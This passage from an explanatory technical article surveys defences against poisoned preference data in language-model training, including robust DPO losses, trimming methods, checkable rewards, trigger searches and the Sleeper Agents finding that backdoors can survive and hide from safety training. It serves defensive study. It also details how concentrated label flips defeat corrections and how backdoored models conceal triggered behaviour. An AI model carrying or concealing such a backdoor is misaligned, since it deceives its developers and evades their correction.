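The test was a simulation, because the researchers did not retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices. It probably understates the protection, since a poisoned reward model had already pushed the later candidates towards the planted opinion. On the Stanford data, however, a clean reward model scored most planted replies above the ones people had preferred, so some planted text might spread without any poisoned preference pairs.

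Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend either a trusted source for the reward model's data or different sources for the two datasets. With different sources, an attacker has to compromise both to carry out the combined attack. However, someone who poisons only the reward model's data can still reinforce things the language model already does. RankPoison made answers longer this way, and Baumgärtner and colleagues expect that their own attack could also work if the target is a very common name. The developer therefore still has to trust the preference data, which filters struggle to clean.

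Keeping the fine-tuning data separate from the preference data helps less with DPO, where poisoned preference pairs were enough to plant a backdoor even when the fine-tuning data was clean. It also fails if both datasets come from the same website or labelling company.

### Correcting for random errors

Robust training keeps every pair but changes the loss so that false labels do less harm. One such method, rDPO, comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with w recorded as the winner, and L(l, w) the loss with the label reversed. The developer assumes that each label had a probability ε, below one half, of being reversed. The new loss is

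rDPO loss = ((1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let a be the loss on a pair with its true label and b the loss with the false one. Before the division, a true label contributes (1 − ε)a − εb and a false label contributes (1 − ε)b − εa. True labels occur with probability 1 − ε and false ones with probability ε, so the b terms cancel in the weighted average, leaving (1 − 2ε)a. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives a. On average, the model trains as if nobody had reversed any labels.

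*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO clearly outperformed ordinary DPO on noisy preferences, including in a test with Llama 2 7B. rDPO also outperformed cDPO, a common heuristic that adds a share of the reversed loss, whereas rDPO subtracts it.

The correction is right only on average over random flips. In the DPO gradient, it adds a constant ε / (1 − 2ε) to every pair's weight. If ε is 5%, each pair gets an extra 0.056, whatever its subject. Random flips weaken the honest signal evenly across the dataset, so an even boost repairs it, but the same boost may not be enough if an attacker concentrates the flips on one subject.

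Suppose the attacker in the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs puts all 500 false labels among the 600 pairs about drug interactions. An ε of 5% is right for the dataset as a whole, but only 100 of the 600 labels on drug interactions, or 17%, are true. With rDPO, the model learns as if only (0.167 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 13%, of them were true. The correction slightly strengthens the attack, and a higher ε would strengthen it further. The same happens with a backdoor if every pair that contains the trigger has a false label.

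### Limiting the model's confidence

Other methods keep the model from becoming too certain of any label. One is identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss, as given in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), is

IPO loss = (log(p(w) / q(w)) − log(p(l) / q(l)) − 1/(2τ))²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest when the lead is exactly 1/(2τ), a target the developer sets. A pair at the target no longer changes the model, which prevents a few false labels from producing extreme probabilities. But a pair's weight under IPO grows in proportion to its distance from the target, without limit, while its weight under DPO never exceeds 1. A false label on a pair that the model ranks confidently can therefore have a very strong effect under IPO.

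Distributionally robust methods train the model for the worst case among all datasets that resemble the observed one. They differ in which parts of the data may vary and by how much. WDPO and KLDPO let the whole distribution of preferences shift within a set distance. Dr.DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), deals with errors in individual pairs. In effect, it gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, like a gentler version of the loss filter.

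Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow for changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the labels. For the labels, they assume that each one could be wrong with a probability of up to ρ, and they train against the worst case. If m is the DPO margin, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(m) + ρ × max(m, 0)

The added penalty makes the loss lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ) / ρ), which is 2.2 when ρ is 10% and 1.4 when it is 20%.

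Jian and Yang compared this label component with DPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and pairs of short texts that a reward model had scored for fear and anger. They reversed 10% to 40% of the training labels, either at random or on the pairs with the widest gap in reward, then measured how many clean test pairs each trained model ranked correctly.

All the methods got worse as the share of false labels rose. With random flips, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat ordinary DPO and roughly matched Dr.DPO. With wide-gap flips, Dr.DPO did well at the lower rates and TPO did best at the higher ones. This pattern makes sense if a few false labels on wide-gap pairs have a high loss, which Dr.DPO discounts. Once there are many, the model starts to learn from them and their loss falls, so Dr.DPO discounts them less.

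The test has several limits as a guide to defence:

- Jian and Yang chose each method's settings with clean validation data, which a developer with suspect labels may not have.
- They never set rDPO's ε above 20%, even when they had reversed 40% of the labels.
- The flips had no trigger, and the poisoning rates were far higher than most attacks in earlier sections needed.
- They measured how the models ranked responses, not what they wrote.

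TPO also shares a weakness with rDPO. Its worst case sets the same limit ρ on the doubt about every pair in a group, but a real attacker reverses some labels completely and leaves the rest alone.

These methods can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On unpoisoned data from the same benchmark, the Llama model ranked 84.2% of test pairs correctly with Dr.DPO and 88.8% with ordinary DPO.

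### Guarantees against chosen flips

Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K to defend against an attacker who can reverse any K labels. It scores each pair of responses by how much reversing the label could shift the gradient. This score is β times the length of the difference between their features. It is the same whichever response is marked as better, so an attacker can't lower it by reversing the label. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not they are poisoned. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

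They prove that, for any choice of at most K flips, the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

B + K × s / (N − K)

Here N is the number of pairs, s is the highest score left after trimming, and B is the distortion that trimming would cause on clean data. This also limits how far the trained model can be from the clean one. The proof doesn't cover injected pairs, and it requires a log-linear model, training that stays within a bounded region around the starting point, and a K at least as large as the true number of flips.

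The theorem doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. With no defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The paper's general upper limit for B is at least as large as that. Whether trimming helps therefore depends on the data and the attack.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels reversed. They used a log-linear model with 384 features from a small text-embedding network. The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate responses differed from those of a model trained on clean labels, so lower numbers are better. For the targeted attack, all three versions also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

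| Labels reversed | No trimming | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Pairs chosen to reach a target model | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The 0.018 measures only the effect of losing 30% of the data, because the attacker in that test reversed exactly the 48,000 pairs that Trim-K removes, so no false labels remained. Trim-K reduced the damage from the targeted attack by just 9%. In further tests, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were reversed, but at lower rates they could do more harm than the attack, so a developer who expects 1% poison might be better off without them.

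Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a stronger attacker, who may change the responses as well as the labels in a share ε of the pairs. Their general approach has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model, keep the share 1 − ε of pairs that it explains best, and refit it. Repeat until the fit stops improving.
2. Find the range of reward models that are plausible given the data.
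3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of those reward models.

The repeated trimming resembles the loss filter, and the caution in the last step is meant to cover the remaining uncertainty. Mandal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the result falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the data is informative about every combination of features, this limit grows almost in proportion to ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Under weaker assumptions it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε, which are 0.1 and 0.32 when 1% of the data is corrupted.

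Those roots are then multiplied by factors that increase with the number of features. For 384 features and single responses, the square-root version gives about 750, ignoring constants. In the same setting, two responses' rewards can differ by at most about 39, so the guarantee rules out nothing unless the constants are tiny. The proofs also assume linear rewards and a known ε.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove a guarantee in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* for training that collects comparisons as it goes. Their algorithm requests each comparison many times and slightly raises its estimate of every option, so that false votes are less likely to make it abandon a good one. The defender must know the maximum number of answers per option that the attacker can change. In a simulation of an agent moving around an 11-by-11 grid, the defended agent took the best action 97.72% of the time,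 the same as without an attack.

However, the paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion simulated comparisons per option, of which the attacker could change fewer than one in a million. No project could collect that much human feedback. The researchers also point out that no algorithm can succeed against an attacker with no limits, who could replace all the feedback. This applies to any defence that learns only from the labels.

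### Rewards that a program can check

If a program can check the model's answers, the developer doesn't need preference labels. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores each one by a fixed rule, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Sanderson and colleagues consider this essentially immune to preference poisoning because it uses no outside labels. The exception they mention is decentralised training, where untrusted computers generate some of the answers and can submit poisoned ones.

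No program can check whether a joke is funny, whether a reply is kind, or whether a chatbot should answer the question about disciplining a pet. Honest people also disagree most on these questions, so false labels are hardest to recognise there. Checkable rewards therefore remove the need for preference labels mostly in tasks where a filter could have checked the labels against an answer key.

Even when tasks have checkable answers, an attacker can poison a model in other ways. Changing the reference answers or the tests changes the reward directly. Code can also pass every test and still switch off a security check, a behaviour that Hillel and colleagues planted through user ratings. An attacker can also poison the pretraining or fine-tuning data. Training on mathematics problems may do little to remove a backdoor planted there, because those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

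### Searching the trained model for a backdoor

A developer can look for a backdoor by adding possible triggers to test prompts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. This is easiest with a reward model, which only has to score existing responses. Even with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the trigger in Rando and Tramèr's experiment cut the reward model's accuracy so sharply that a test on 100 pairs would usually reveal the backdoor.

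Triggers are hard to find because there are so many possible ones. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 possible one-token triggers, and testing each on 100 pairs takes 3.2 million comparisons, which is feasible. But there are about a billion possible two-token triggers and 33 trillion three-token ones. To search for longer triggers, a developer can start with a random string, calculate which replacement tokens would most increase the bad behaviour, keep the best and repeat.

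Such a search works only if the developer knows what behaviour to look for. A search for harmful answers won't find a planted preference for a brand. It can also turn up strings that jailbreak unpoisoned models, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data. Some backdoors don't depend on a fixed string. The one Fu and colleagues planted responded to any year after 2023. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* has no trigger, although a developer might notice that the model mentions one company unusually often.

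### Training a backdoor away

Further safety training might remove a backdoor that nobody has found. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence against relying on this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

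Sanderson and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2026. In all four of their models, clean training with either DPO or PPO almost eliminated the harmful answers that a backdoor in the fine-tuning data had caused. One possible reason for the difference is that Hubinger and colleagues were deliberately trying to build lasting backdoors. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data also directly penalised the harmful answers they had planted.

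Sanderson and colleagues found that the harmful answers returned when they poisoned the preference data too, and concluded that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor. But in those runs the preference training was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor had never gone through a clean stage. In the run that included a clean DPO stage, which used Llama 3 8B, the backdoor did not return. Clean DPO may therefore have removed more of the backdoor than they suggest, at least in that model.

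These results concern backdoors planted through fine-tuning data. The DPO backdoor in the same study survived PPO, but that PPO run used a poisoned reward model, so the result doesn't show whether later clean training would remove a backdoor planted through preference data.
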